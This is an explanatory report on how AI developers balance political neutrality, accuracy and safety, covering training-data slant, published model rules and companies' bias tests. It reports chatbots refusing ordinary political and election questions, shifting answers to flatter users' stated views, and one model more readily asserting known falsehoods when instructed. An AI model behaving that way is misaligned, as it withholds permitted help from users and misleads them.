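# How AI developers balance political neutrality against safety and accuracy in model releases

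## What developers have to weigh when they release a chatbot

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok are products built around large language models, programs that have learned from huge collections of text to continue a passage one word at a time. The companies offer them as general assistants, and people ask them about politics along with everything else. By late 2025, about one in five Americans was asking ChatGPT about politics, according to a survey estimate in *AI's Political Architecture*, an essay on research by the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall.

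Developers have to weigh three demands on a chatbot's answers: political neutrality, accuracy and safety. Political neutrality means that the chatbot should not favour one political side. Accuracy means agreeing with the best available evidence and stating how uncertain that evidence is. Safety means restricting what the model will produce or what customers may use it for. Most requests raise no conflict. If someone asks where to vote, for example, the correct address is also the neutral and safe answer. On a smaller set of questions the demands conflict, and the developer has to give up part of one to meet another.

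### Where political slant can enter

Slant is a lean towards one political side in a response, and its earliest possible source is the training text. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word across a vast sample of web pages, books and articles, and it absorbs opinions along with grammar and facts. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the text behind three open models and used other language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5 per cent of the pre-training documents had a political lean. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by ratios of 1.66 to 6.29 to one across all stages of training. On eight policy issues, such as migration and welfare, the positions in the documents correlated with the models' answers,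 with an average correlation of 0.88. Eight issues are a small sample, and Ceron and colleagues do not claim that changing the text would change the answers in proportion.

A model trained to predict text becomes an assistant through post-training, which Timoneda (2026) outlines in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*. Developers first show the model example requests paired with good responses. Human raters then rank several responses to the same request. Developers use these rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, to score responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. Whoever writes the raters' instructions decides which questions have a right answer and which are matters of opinion. Raters also tend to prefer agreeable responses, so models learn to agree with whatever view the user has expressed.

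Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, trace bias to post-training rather than to the text the models were first trained on. They tested seven open models before and after post-training, asking each which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented incident, such as the shooting down of a stray military aircraft. Six of the seven were close to neutral before post-training. Afterwards, six had shifted toward the developer's home country or region. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 shifted most, from no measurable preference to odds of about 18 to one in China's favour. Six out of seven could be chance (p = 0.125), although a test that also uses the size of the shifts supports the claim more strongly (p = 0.032). Bladon and Bent also acknowledge that the models may have had leanings before post-training that a forced choice between two letters did not reveal.

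The two findings conflict less than they appear to. One concerns domestic policy, and the other concerns disputes between countries. A political lean can also start in the pre-training text and grow during post-training. In the one model family where Ceron and colleagues could follow every stage, the post-training text contained less political content but leaned further left. The first post-training set had about 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 1.8 in the main pre-training set. More important for a developer, repeating post-training costs much less than training a new model from scratch.

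Changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before the user's conversation, is easier still. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents that xAI revised Grok's system prompt repeatedly within one week in July 2025. One addition told the model to rely on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Elon Musk or xAI. Users normally cannot see such edits. In an experiment described in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), researchers turned GPT 5.1 into a left-leaning and a right-leaning fact-checker by changing only the system prompt and the list of permitted news sites.

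Content filters can block a request before the model receives it or change a response before it reaches the user. A chatbot can therefore be slanted without producing a slanted sentence, if its filters stop one side more often than the other. Refusals, meaning responses that decline a request or avoid its substance, are uneven whether the model or a filter causes them. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of several models in several languages, found 2.86 refusals to argue against a position for every refusal to argue for one.

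Searching the web exposes a chatbot to slant that its developer did not write. Shortly before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the broadcaster NPR asked ChatGPT which House candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. The answer put Democrat Sean McCann's plan at the top and cited the Kalamazoo Beacon, a supposed local news site whose 16 stories were all about McCann (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). Google's products avoided promoting sites from the same group. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings of news sources, found partisan local-news lookalikes in 48.2 per cent of 168 election answers from seven chatbots. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan.

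Licensing also affects which sources a chatbot cites. Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5 per cent of its answers, while three other models almost never did. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) attributes this gap partly to which companies respect the BBC's restrictions on automated copying. But a chatbot's answers do not always share the slant of its sources. Truth Search, the chatbot of Donald Trump's platform Truth Social, cited conservative outlets and still came out left of centre on both political quizzes in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that ordinary search results failed more often than chatbots on foreign propaganda.

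### What a release decision consists of

A developer with a finished model can launch it, delay it for more work, launch it with restrictions, adjust it after launch or withdraw it. Outsiders seldom learn of a delay, but restrictions are easier to spot. When Brookings gave seven chatbots two political quizzes in 2025, Gemini declined every question however often the testers insisted, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined far more questions than the previous version. Adjustments can be very fast. In July 2025, Grok answered that misinformation was the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk apologised for the answer and promised a fix by morning, and the next day's version answered that the biggest threat was low fertility. Withdrawal is rarer, though Google suspended Gemini's generation of pictures of people in 2024 after it produced historically inaccurate images of Nazis and American founders.

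Developers restrict chatbots in two ways, which critics often confuse. Content limits stop a model from producing certain material for anyone, such as instructions for a bomb. Use limits restrict what customers may do with the product, even if the text is harmless. For example, an ordinary campaign email breaks no content limit, but a use limit could forbid a customer to send a million of them under false names. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave, and its separate usage policies set out what customers may do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also ranks the rules for models. Users cannot override the hard rules against serious harm, but truthfulness and objectivity are defaults that they can set aside by explicit instruction. One goal of the Model Spec is to keep the company's "license to operate", so OpenAI openly takes public and official reaction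 into account.

### Three questions on which the aims conflict

Evidence shows that humans are causing global warming, a conclusion that pleases Democrats more than Republicans in the United States. Presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favours one is called false balance, and a chatbot that did this with global warming would look neutral but be wrong. Google's Gemini gave an extreme example in February 2024, when a user asked whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had harmed society more and it answered that this was up to each individual to decide. Google quickly fixed that answer.

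On climate, most current systems give accuracy priority over neutrality. Timoneda ran 7,500 conversations with six systems, in which scripted users revealed a political view, asked a question and then pressed twice for a direct answer. Five of the six kept to the scientific position regardless of the user's politics, while Grok conceded the most to sceptics. The difficulty is deciding which questions to treat this way. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) sketch a decision tree for sorting political requests, but they name the climate question as one it would handle badly, because people would answer the tree's own questions differently. The fact that humans are warming the planet also does not determine how high a carbon tax should be.

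Abortion law is a question of the latter sort. Facts such as what a statute permits or how a procedure works are relevant, but they don't settle how to weigh a pregnant woman's freedom against the moral status of a fetus. Accuracy therefore gives the developer little guidance, and each way of responding has a drawback, as Timoneda explains. Anyone can quote a direct answer as the company's position. Agreeing with each user avoids that problem but may look like manipulation once users compare answers. Declining to take a side avoids both problems but gives the user less help.

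Developers have settled this differently. In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 took positions on abortion and leaned towards the views the user had revealed. Google's Gemma 4 declined for everybody. Claude Opus 4.8 took a position with 35 per cent of strongly conservative users and almost no one else, while Grok 4.3 moved towards the user's views only when the user was conservative. An average score can hide these differences. On a scale from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases), a chatbot that always declines, one that gives everyone the same balanced answer and one that agrees with each user can all average 5. Many developers' tests measure even-handedness, which means giving opposing political requests equal depth, engagement and quality, rather than the chatbot's own opinion.

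When a user asks for a savage attack on a religion, neutrality runs into a safety limit. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger Zvi, lists the headings of OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, which include a rule against hateful content directed at protected groups and another in favour of presenting perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. Within a sentence, a harsh text can slide from attacking doctrine, which is expressing an opinion, to attacking believers, which can feed harassment.

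A safety limit is slanted if it lets the model write a harsh attack on Christianity but not Islam, or the reverse. Refusing all such requests treats the religions alike but favors their defenders over their critics, since the model will still write a glowing tribute. The lopsided refusals in *Clash of Languages* suggest that this concern is not just theoretical. The most defensible rule seems to be to permit attacks on any doctrine and refuse attacks on any group of believers, but developers would still have to decide where criticism of a faith becomes hatred of its followers, which is also politically contested.

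### Slant as readers see it and as tests score it

Complaints about bias often mix perceived slant with measured slant. Perceived slant is what people report when they read a response. Measured slant is a score from a test, such as a political quiz or an LLM grader, which is a language model that scores another model's responses. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall studied perceived slant by showing Americans chatbot answers to contested questions. On whether to abolish the death penalty, readers placed the answer from Alibaba's Qwen well to the left, Gemini's in the middle and Amazon Nova's fairly far to the right, though no fact makes any of the three correct. Readers' party affiliation affects their judgements, but less than one might expect. Even Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of the five models shown.

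Grok shows how much results can differ between methods. Those American readers, in late summer 2025, rated it the most left-leaning of the major models. Brookings found that it had moved right on one quiz, the Political Compass Test, but came out as an "establishment liberal" on a Pew Research Center quiz. In Sweden, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports a study of about 148,000 generated texts on 107 election issues. Grok was the only model that stood apart from the others, and it did so on migration, crime and gender. Some of the disagreement reflects real changes between versions of Grok, and the rest comes from differences in the country, the questions and who or what judged the answers.

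Perceived slant matters for trust, and automatic scores can't replace human judgments of it because LLM graders frequently disagree with human readers. Neither readers' perceptions of slant nor automatic scores of it show whether an answer is accurate. A reader may see bias in a correct statement about the climate, for example.

### Whether full neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues argue that no chatbot could be fully neutral. Some of their reasons are philosophical. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which some political views reject. Moderation is itself a political position, and silence tends to favour the stronger side. Neutrality would also be hard to verify, since nobody can foresee all the consequences of an answer or read the intentions behind it. Their other reasons are technical. People with their own views write the training text and rank the responses,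 and because a model's output varies between attempts, a system that is neutral on average can still give a biased answer.

Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they do not conclude that developers should give up on it. They describe eight ways to approximate it, but none meets all five of their criteria: usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and respect for the user's control.

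| Approximation | What the developer does | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Has the model decline the request | Usefulness, user control |
| Avoidance | Has it offer related information without a direct answer | Clarity, user control |
| Reasonable pluralism | Has it present all reasonable views | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | Labels a biased response as biased | Safety, fairness |
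| Uniform neutrality | Gives every user the same treatment | User control |
| Reflective neutrality | Matches the system to each user's own bias | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Publishes the system's known biases | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Leaves users to choose among differently biased systems | Safety, clarity |

The philosophical argument is strong against a company that calls its model neutral without qualification, but much weaker against a narrower promise. For example, anyone can check whether a chatbot writes equally good essays for and against a tax cut, even if the choice to value equal treatment is not itself neutral. Fisher and colleagues similarly grant that a restricted neutrality, in which nobody justifies a rule by the superiority of one way of life, may be possible for people who already accept tolerance. *Political Neutrality as Balanced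 Approval* (2026) offers another reply, defining neutrality by how far people on opposing sides approve of the same response, which a survey can measure. The technical point about variation is also somewhat weaker when people judge a system on thousands of answers. Developers still have to work out which approximation of neutrality suits which question. Presenting all reasonable views makes sense for abortion law, but for the cause of global warming it invites false balance.

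Evidence on how developers make these choices comes from their published rules, their own tests, outside audits, studies with people, training experiments, case histories, government records, and market and polling data. This evidence is incomplete because companies rarely publish the internal deliberations behind a release. OpenAI states that its Model Spec does not cover its entire training process or every internal policy distinction. Hindi (2026), in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, quotes Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan asking for "some clarity" about the value systems companies now build in. Researchers mostly have to infer a chatbot's policy from its behaviour, which is ambiguous. The same refusal to discuss abortion, for example, could come from a considered principle or a badly tuned filter.

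## Published rules: what companies say their models should do

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each published rules for how their chatbots should behave, and each trains its models to follow them. OpenAI writes its Model Spec mainly for people, as a rulebook with worked examples. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) mainly for the chatbot itself, and credits several Claude models among the contributors. Google relies on two short web pages, *Our approach to the Gemini app* and *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app*. Neither page has a date, but Axios reported their publication in July 2024 (*Google lays out behavior code for Gemini chatbot*).

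OpenAI changes its rules often, and its *Model Release Notes* list four updates between September 2025 and August 2026. The August update clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. OpenAI released the latest version on October 29, 2026, and explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it reorganised the rules around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. The release note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, also mentions changes to some default behaviours. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz compared the new text with the old and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The OpenAI rules below come from the version of October 27, 2025, which is therefore still a good guide to the company's position, though individual defaults may have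 changed.

### Contested topics and the model's own opinion

OpenAI (2025) says its models should answer factual questions, such as "Is the Earth flat?", from the evidence. On moral questions, such as "Should euthanasia be legal?", they should describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural views without taking a stance. They should still state clearly that fundamental violations of human rights, such as slavery and genocide, are wrong. They should also answer plainly when no valid opposing view exists, as when someone asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports.

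These exceptions depend on a judgement about which moral questions are settled, and OpenAI gives examples of settled questions but no test for recognising them. Both sides of the abortion debate, for instance, describe it as a matter of fundamental rights, so readers can't tell from the exception alone whether abortion belongs with euthanasia or with slavery. The euthanasia example suggests that OpenAI would want the model to stay neutral on abortion. The company admits that its principle may be controversial, because the model may remain neutral on things that some people consider morally wrong.

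If a user asks whether the model believes in affirmative action, OpenAI allows it either to say it has no opinion and offer to present several, or to call the topic complex and summarise both sides. If the user insists that it pick a side, the model in OpenAI's example flips an imaginary coin. When asked to argue for a position, however, the model should generally do so for any position on a spectrum of opinion. This includes the claim that Stalin was a good leader, although OpenAI's sample answer to that request also mentions the millions of deaths.

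Google calls public interest issues and political, religious and moral beliefs "potentially divisive". On these topics, Gemini should present several points of view unless the user has asked for a particular one. If a user who hasn't shared an opinion asks for Gemini's, it should respond with a range of views. Google's example of a question without a clear answer is whether North Dakota is better than South Dakota, a much easier question than abortion. Google gives no example of a user who states a political view and then asks for Gemini's, the situation in which Timoneda found that several chatbots shifted towards the user's view. In Google's example of one-sided writing, a user requests a letter on how lower taxes help communities, and Gemini simply writes it.

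Anthropic has put more emphasis on how Claude's answers come across. In a November 2025 post, the company said it wants people across the political spectrum to see Claude as fair and trustworthy. Fortune (2025) noted that the post appeared as the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic also described rewarding Claude during training for responses that fit a set of character traits. One of these traits, quoted in *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness*, a news report on the post, is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as either conservative or liberal.

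Taken literally, this trait could work against accuracy. In the United States, a reader who sees a chatbot state flatly that humans are warming the planet may well guess that it is liberal, and the surest way to prevent that guess would be false balance. Anthropic evidently doesn't intend that. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) commits the company to accurate as well as balanced answers on political topics. The constitution, published two months after the trait, also has final authority, and Anthropic aims to keep all its other guidance consistent with it.

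The companies also differ over how much space each side should get. Anthropic aims for even-handedness, which means treating each side equally. OpenAI wants the strongest arguments for each position, but with attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. The two standards would probably produce similar answers on a question of values such as the death penalty. They give different answers when one side has few supporters or weak evidence. OpenAI's two criteria can also conflict, since a false belief may be very popular, and OpenAI does not specify whose acceptance counts.

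### What happens when the evidence favours one side

OpenAI says its models should answer factual questions by emphasising the position with the strongest scientific support. A model may explain that a theory has no evidence behind it, but it should not issue a blanket condemnation or try to persuade the user. Because OpenAI's definition of objectivity includes following the evidence, this rule removes much of the conflict between neutrality and accuracy. The conflict remains when people disagree about whether a question is factual.

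In Google's clearest example, a user asks for arguments that the moon landing was fake. Gemini should first explain, in a warm tone, that the claim isn't factual and provide the facts, then mention that some people believe it and give their popular arguments.

If a user uploads an article about climate change and asks for a summary, Google wants Gemini to add no new information or value judgements. A summary of a misleading article would then repeat its errors without comment. The rule is reasonable, since a summary is supposed to report what the document contains, but it shows that Google sometimes puts following the request ahead of correcting errors.

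Google also includes a narrow accuracy rule among its safety limits. Gemini should not produce false statements that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances, such as medical information that conflicts with scientific consensus. This rule covers false claims about vaccines, but usually not false claims about the cause of global warming or the result of an election, where only Google's general preference for factual answers applies.

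### Which rule has priority

OpenAI ranks its rules most explicitly. It assigns every rule and instruction one of five levels of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. The rules that matter most for politics are in three of these levels.

| Level | Who can set the rule aside | Main political rules |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | No hateful content about protected groups; no targeted manipulation of political views; no praise for violent extremism |
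| User | Users, or the businesses that build products on the model, by explicit instruction | Be objective; don't lie; argue any side on request |
| Guideline | The same people, even through context alone | Never avoid a topic just because it is controversial |

Safety limits therefore override both neutrality and accuracy. When two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing. Objectivity and honesty rank equally.

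OpenAI gives its rule on controversial topics a low rank, even though it argues strongly for the rule. It writes that refusing to discuss a polarising topic "is itself a form of agenda", because silence supports the status quo. Its example of a violation is a model that evades a question about the Tiananmen Square massacre. The low rank lets businesses keep their chatbots off politics without special permission, which a bank has good reason to do with a customer service chatbot.

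Businesses can also give the model a political slant. In one of OpenAI's examples, a business instructs the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model does so when a user asks what it believes. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. It allows such instructions in other companies' products, subject to its policies on deception, but sets a stricter standard for ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases that undermine users' ability to form informed opinions. OpenAI has also promised never to intentionally compromise objectivity through its own system messages in ChatGPT. The promise matters because system messages are easy to change, as xAI's edits to Grok showed, but outsiders would struggle to check whether OpenAI keeps it.

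Google ranks its priorities more loosely. It calls serving the user Gemini's "top priority" and lets users direct the chatbot within its safety limits, even if the result offends other people. It does not say whether balance or factual accuracy comes first. For questions that are both informational and divisive, Google's pages offer only examples.

### Two test questions

If a user asks whether humans are causing global warming, OpenAI's rules lead ChatGPT to answer with a plain yes and give little space to the minority view. Google's rules lead Gemini to the same answer if it treats the question as informational, as the moon landing example suggests it should. If Gemini treated the question as divisive, the rule on presenting several points of view could produce false balance.

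The answers the rules call for differ more if the user asks for arguments that humans are not causing global warming. Gemini should explain why the claim is wrong before giving the popular arguments for it. Under OpenAI's rules, the model should probably write the case as asked, perhaps with a caveat like the one about Stalin. This is an inference, because OpenAI's examples of one-sided arguments are about building heights, taxes and political leaders, and none involves denying a scientific finding. Google's approach protects a casual reader better, though a student preparing for a debate would find OpenAI's more useful.

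If a user asks for a savage attack on a religion, both companies' rules appear to permit harsh criticism of its doctrine, and neither company treats religions differently. One of OpenAI's examples condemns "conversion therapy" while noting that the target is the practice, not any religion or group. Google warns that users may create content that others find offensive.

OpenAI and Google word their limits on attacks on believers differently. OpenAI forbids slurs, insults and any language that demeans a religious group. Google forbids malicious attacks, bullying, dehumanising statements, calls for discrimination and suggestions that a protected group is inferior or fundamentally evil. An essay that mocks a religion's followers as gullible breaks OpenAI's rule because it insults them. It breaks Google's rule only if the mockery counts as a malicious attack, and reasonable reviewers could disagree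 about that.

The companies also differ on satire. Google considers artistic purpose when it judges an output. OpenAI's exception covers hateful material presented objectively for critical, analytical or educational reasons, if the text doesn't endorse it. A comic monologue that ridicules believers would more likely be allowed under Google's rules.

### Elections

OpenAI's main content limit on politics is on persuasion targeted at specific people or groups. The model may write a persuasive speech for a candidate to give to a general audience. It must not write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, or posts that exploit the economic anxieties of young British adults. The limit applies even when people ask to be persuaded themselves. In one example, a 41-year-old father describes his interests, names the candidate he favours and asks the model to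 change his mind. The model should offer relevant information and general arguments for the other candidate, but not tailor the persuasion to him. OpenAI's reason is that anyone could otherwise get around the rule by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

OpenAI's usage policies separately prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. A campaign worker who asks for an ordinary stump speech may therefore get one from the model and still break the terms of service. Drawing the line at targeting treats all parties alike on paper, but the line is unclear in practice because nearly all political writing has some audience in mind. A speech for "working families," for example, is already somewhat targeted.

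Anthropic said in its April 2026 policy, issued ahead of the US midterms, that accurate and impartial answers about parties, candidates and voting could benefit democracy.

Neither of Google's pages mentions elections, and a user who had read only those pages would have expected a balanced answer to a question about them. But Gemini was the most restrictive of the major chatbots on the subject. All Global News' *Gemini's Political Question Limits* (2025) describes tests by the technology site TechCrunch in which Gemini frequently declined questions about elections and political figures, while Claude, Meta AI and ChatGPT consistently answered. A writer for Android Authority, another technology site, supported Gemini's caution on violence, health and money but thought that blocking basic political questions went too far.

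### Why behaviour can depart from the rules

Published rules are evidence of what companies intend, but all three companies warn that their models may not follow them. Google cautions that Gemini may sometimes violate its guidelines or reflect limited viewpoints, especially with challenging prompts. Anthropic promises to disclose departures from the constitution, for example in the system cards it publishes with new models.

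OpenAI explains the gap in most detail. It usually writes the Model Spec for behaviour it expects within about three months, so training may lag behind the text. Training can also teach the wrong behaviour by accident, and it can't cover every situation users will create. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation. For example, it might learn to be neutral about the controversies in its training examples but not about new ones. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well its models follow the rules.

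Detailed rules still help outsiders tell whether a model's behavior is a policy or a fault. If ChatGPT evades a question about Tiananmen Square, anyone can point to OpenAI's own example and call the answer a failure. Google is harder to hold to its request for balance, since almost any answer that mentions two views could qualify as balanced. But examples help only if they cover hard cases. Mowshowitz's main new criticism of the October 2026 Model Spec is that many of the examples OpenAI added have obvious answers, and so don't show the model or the reader what to do in difficult cases.

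## The companies' own tests for political bias

A company that publishes rules for its chatbot must also test whether the chatbot follows them. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described a large test for political bias. Both tests use LLM graders because people would take too long to read thousands of answers for every new model. They measure different things, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

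### OpenAI's charged questions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics taken from US party platforms and from cultural debates on subjects such as parenting. For each topic, one question is neutral, two lean mildly left or right, and two are emotionally charged. The neutral question on immigration is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged liberal question is worded as a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one as a claim that the country is being invaded and a call for the military.

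The researchers also wrote reference responses to show what an objective answer would look like under the Model Spec. They identified five kinds of bias after studying how their models' answers fell short.

| Kind of bias | What counts as bias |
|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismissing the user's view in political terms, for example by putting the user's words in scare quotes |
| User escalation | Adopting the user's political stance and amplifying it |
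| Personal political expression | Presenting political opinions as the model's own |
| Asymmetric coverage | Emphasising one side when several legitimate views exist and the user hasn't asked for only one |
| Political refusals | Declining a political question without a reason that the Model Spec accepts |

The grader is GPT-5 thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers. It lists the problems of each kind, scores them, and gives the whole response a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and OpenAI reports about 30 per cent less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models. The absolute change is small, since 30 per cent of GPT-4o's score is about 0.03. Even the reference responses score above zero, and if some of the score is unavoidable, the avoidable part may have fallen by more than 30 per cent.

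OpenAI's models were nearly objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderately biased on charged ones. Their most common faults were stating opinions as their own, covering one side more fully and escalating the user's emotion. Refusals were rare. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones. This could be because the models agree more readily with liberals or because the liberal questions were more provocative, and OpenAI does not say which.

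OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that less than 0.01 per cent of responses show signs of political bias. That would be fewer than 100,000 in every billion responses.

The rate is low partly because most conversations are not about politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) puts politics, public policy and social issues at about 5.75 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai, based on 250,000 conversations from one week. If ChatGPT's share were similar, a rate of 0.01 per cent across all responses would equal about 0.17 per cent of political ones, or one in 575. That is still low, but the estimate is rough because it uses a figure from a different product a year later. The number of biased answers would also rise near an election. On Election Day in November 2026, about 10 per cent of US conversations on Claude.ai touched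 on politics, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026).

A bigger uncertainty is what counts as a sign of bias. Even the reference responses score above zero, so OpenAI presumably counted only responses above some cut-off, which it does not state. A lower cut-off could raise the rate considerably. In Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet*, OpenAI's researchers accept that the public probably perceives more bias than they measured.

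The test also leaves out answers that draw on web searches, because separate systems choose the sources. It would therefore have missed the ChatGPT answer that relied on the Kalamazoo Beacon. The Decoder noted that OpenAI developed the framework mainly for English and the United States and used its own definitions of bias. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same five kinds of bias appear in other regions.

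### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic tests whether a model treats two opposing requests alike. It had used a manual version of this test since February 2025, and *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) introduced an automated version with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts cover nine types of task, including persuasive essays, funny stories, evaluations of evidence and requests for the model's opinion.

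Anthropic's published example concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. Suppose that one user asks for a persuasive essay in favour of the Democrats' policy and another asks for one in favour of the Republicans'. The model writes three detailed paragraphs for the first user and a few bullet points for the second. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the grader, then judges the responses in three ways:

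- **Even-handedness:** The pair scores badly, because the two responses differ in depth and probably in the strength of their evidence.
- **Opposing perspectives:** The grader looks for counterarguments and for qualifications such as "however". If neither response has any, neither gets credit.
- **Refusals:** The model attempted both tasks, so it has refused nothing.

If the model expanded the bullet points into an equally good essay, the pair would score well on even-handedness but get no credit for opposing perspectives. Leaving those out isn't necessarily a fault, because both users asked for one-sided essays. If the model declined to write the Republican essay, it would score badly on both even-handedness and refusals.

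Anthropic ran the test on six models and treats even-handedness as the main result.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | 31% or less | Below 9% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | 34% | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | 31% or less | Below 9% |
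| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | 31% | 9% |

If each pair either passes or fails, Gemini failed about 40, GPT-5 about 150 and Llama about 460. Anthropic regards the top four models as similarly even-handed and warns that scores may vary between runs by more than the reported confidence intervals, so the order of those four means little. The gap between them and Llama is far too large to be explained by variation between runs.

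GPT-5's score is harder to interpret because the models were tested under different conditions. Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their companies' system prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without one. Claude's prompt included instructions to be even-handed. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's 89 per cent may not reflect what ChatGPT users see. However, Gemini scored highest without a system prompt, so the lack of one does not by itself produce a low score.

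GPT-5's fifth place does not contradict OpenAI's result either, because OpenAI compared GPT-5 only with its own earlier models. OpenAI also does not count one-sided coverage as bias when the user has asked for one side, and many of Anthropic's prompts are requests for one side.

Each test can miss faults that the other would catch. Suppose a liberal and a conservative each ask a chatbot whether it would support their side's policy, and it warmly says yes to both. Anthropic's grader could rate the pair even-handed because both users got the same treatment, but OpenAI's grader should penalise both answers for stating personal opinions and for escalation. This fault is realistic, since Timoneda found that chatbots shifted towards the views users had revealed. OpenAI's grader, however, scores each response separately, so it could pass two acceptable essays even if one is much better.

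Neither test scores accuracy. Anthropic tells Claude to be factually accurate, but its even-handedness criterion rewards similar strength of evidence on both sides. Some prompts ask what research supports a position. If the research favours one side, honest answers for the two sides will differ in strength, and a model could raise its score through false balance, by making the weaker case sound better than it is. OpenAI reduces this risk by penalising one-sided coverage only where several legitimate views exist, but the grader must decide which views are legitimate.

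### Why a GPT-5 grader disagreed about Llama 4

Anthropic had other models grade some of the responses to see whether the results depended on using Claude as the grader. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for human raters in a similar exercise. Anthropic concludes that models are more consistent graders than people.

Much of that agreement could be chance, because most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90 per cent of pairs at random would still agree on 82 per cent of them. Agreement also doesn't show that the graders are right, since two language models can both miss something that a human reader would notice.

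Claude and GPT-5 disagreed most when grading Llama 4, according to the appendix to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Anthropic's staff read the responses involved and found that GPT-5 had sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed. In some of these pairs, one answer sounded helpful but avoided the request, for example by saying only that the issue is complex and that people disagree. In others, both answers were helpful but one was clearer, better supported and more persuasive.

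Claude's stricter reading is closer to Anthropic's written criterion, which requires similar depth, engagement and evidence. Users are also likely to notice the difference if one person asks for an essay in favour of gun control and gets it in full, while another asks for an argument against it and is told that opinions vary. Still, a polite evasion is less biased than a refusal or an attack, and a grader could reasonably treat it more leniently.

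Part of the gap may come from how the check was run. It used only 250 prompts, and Claude's scores came from the probability it assigned to the next word or word fragment, while GPT-5's came from the text it generated. Anthropic therefore could not apply the same confidence threshold to both graders when deciding whether a pair passed.

The graders' overall scores for the models were strongly correlated (r = 0.86 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on even-handedness). With so few models, one very low scorer such as Llama can account for much of this correlation. The check supports the finding that Llama 4 was less even-handed than its rivals, but not the exact size of the gap.

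### Results in 2026 system cards

Anthropic has kept using the test. In September 2026, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reported that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 per cent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 per cent for its predecessor, Mythos 5. Both were tested without a system prompt. The gain came from requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 per cent, so the model did not become more even-handed by declining more requests.

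Mythos 5.1 improved on political neutrality but did worse on some tests of safety and honesty. Anthropic found that it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It was also more likely to assert something it knew to be false when a system prompt told it to and it judged the harm to be low. Anthropic released the model anyway, with safety instructions in Claude.ai's system prompt that improved its handling of harmful requests.

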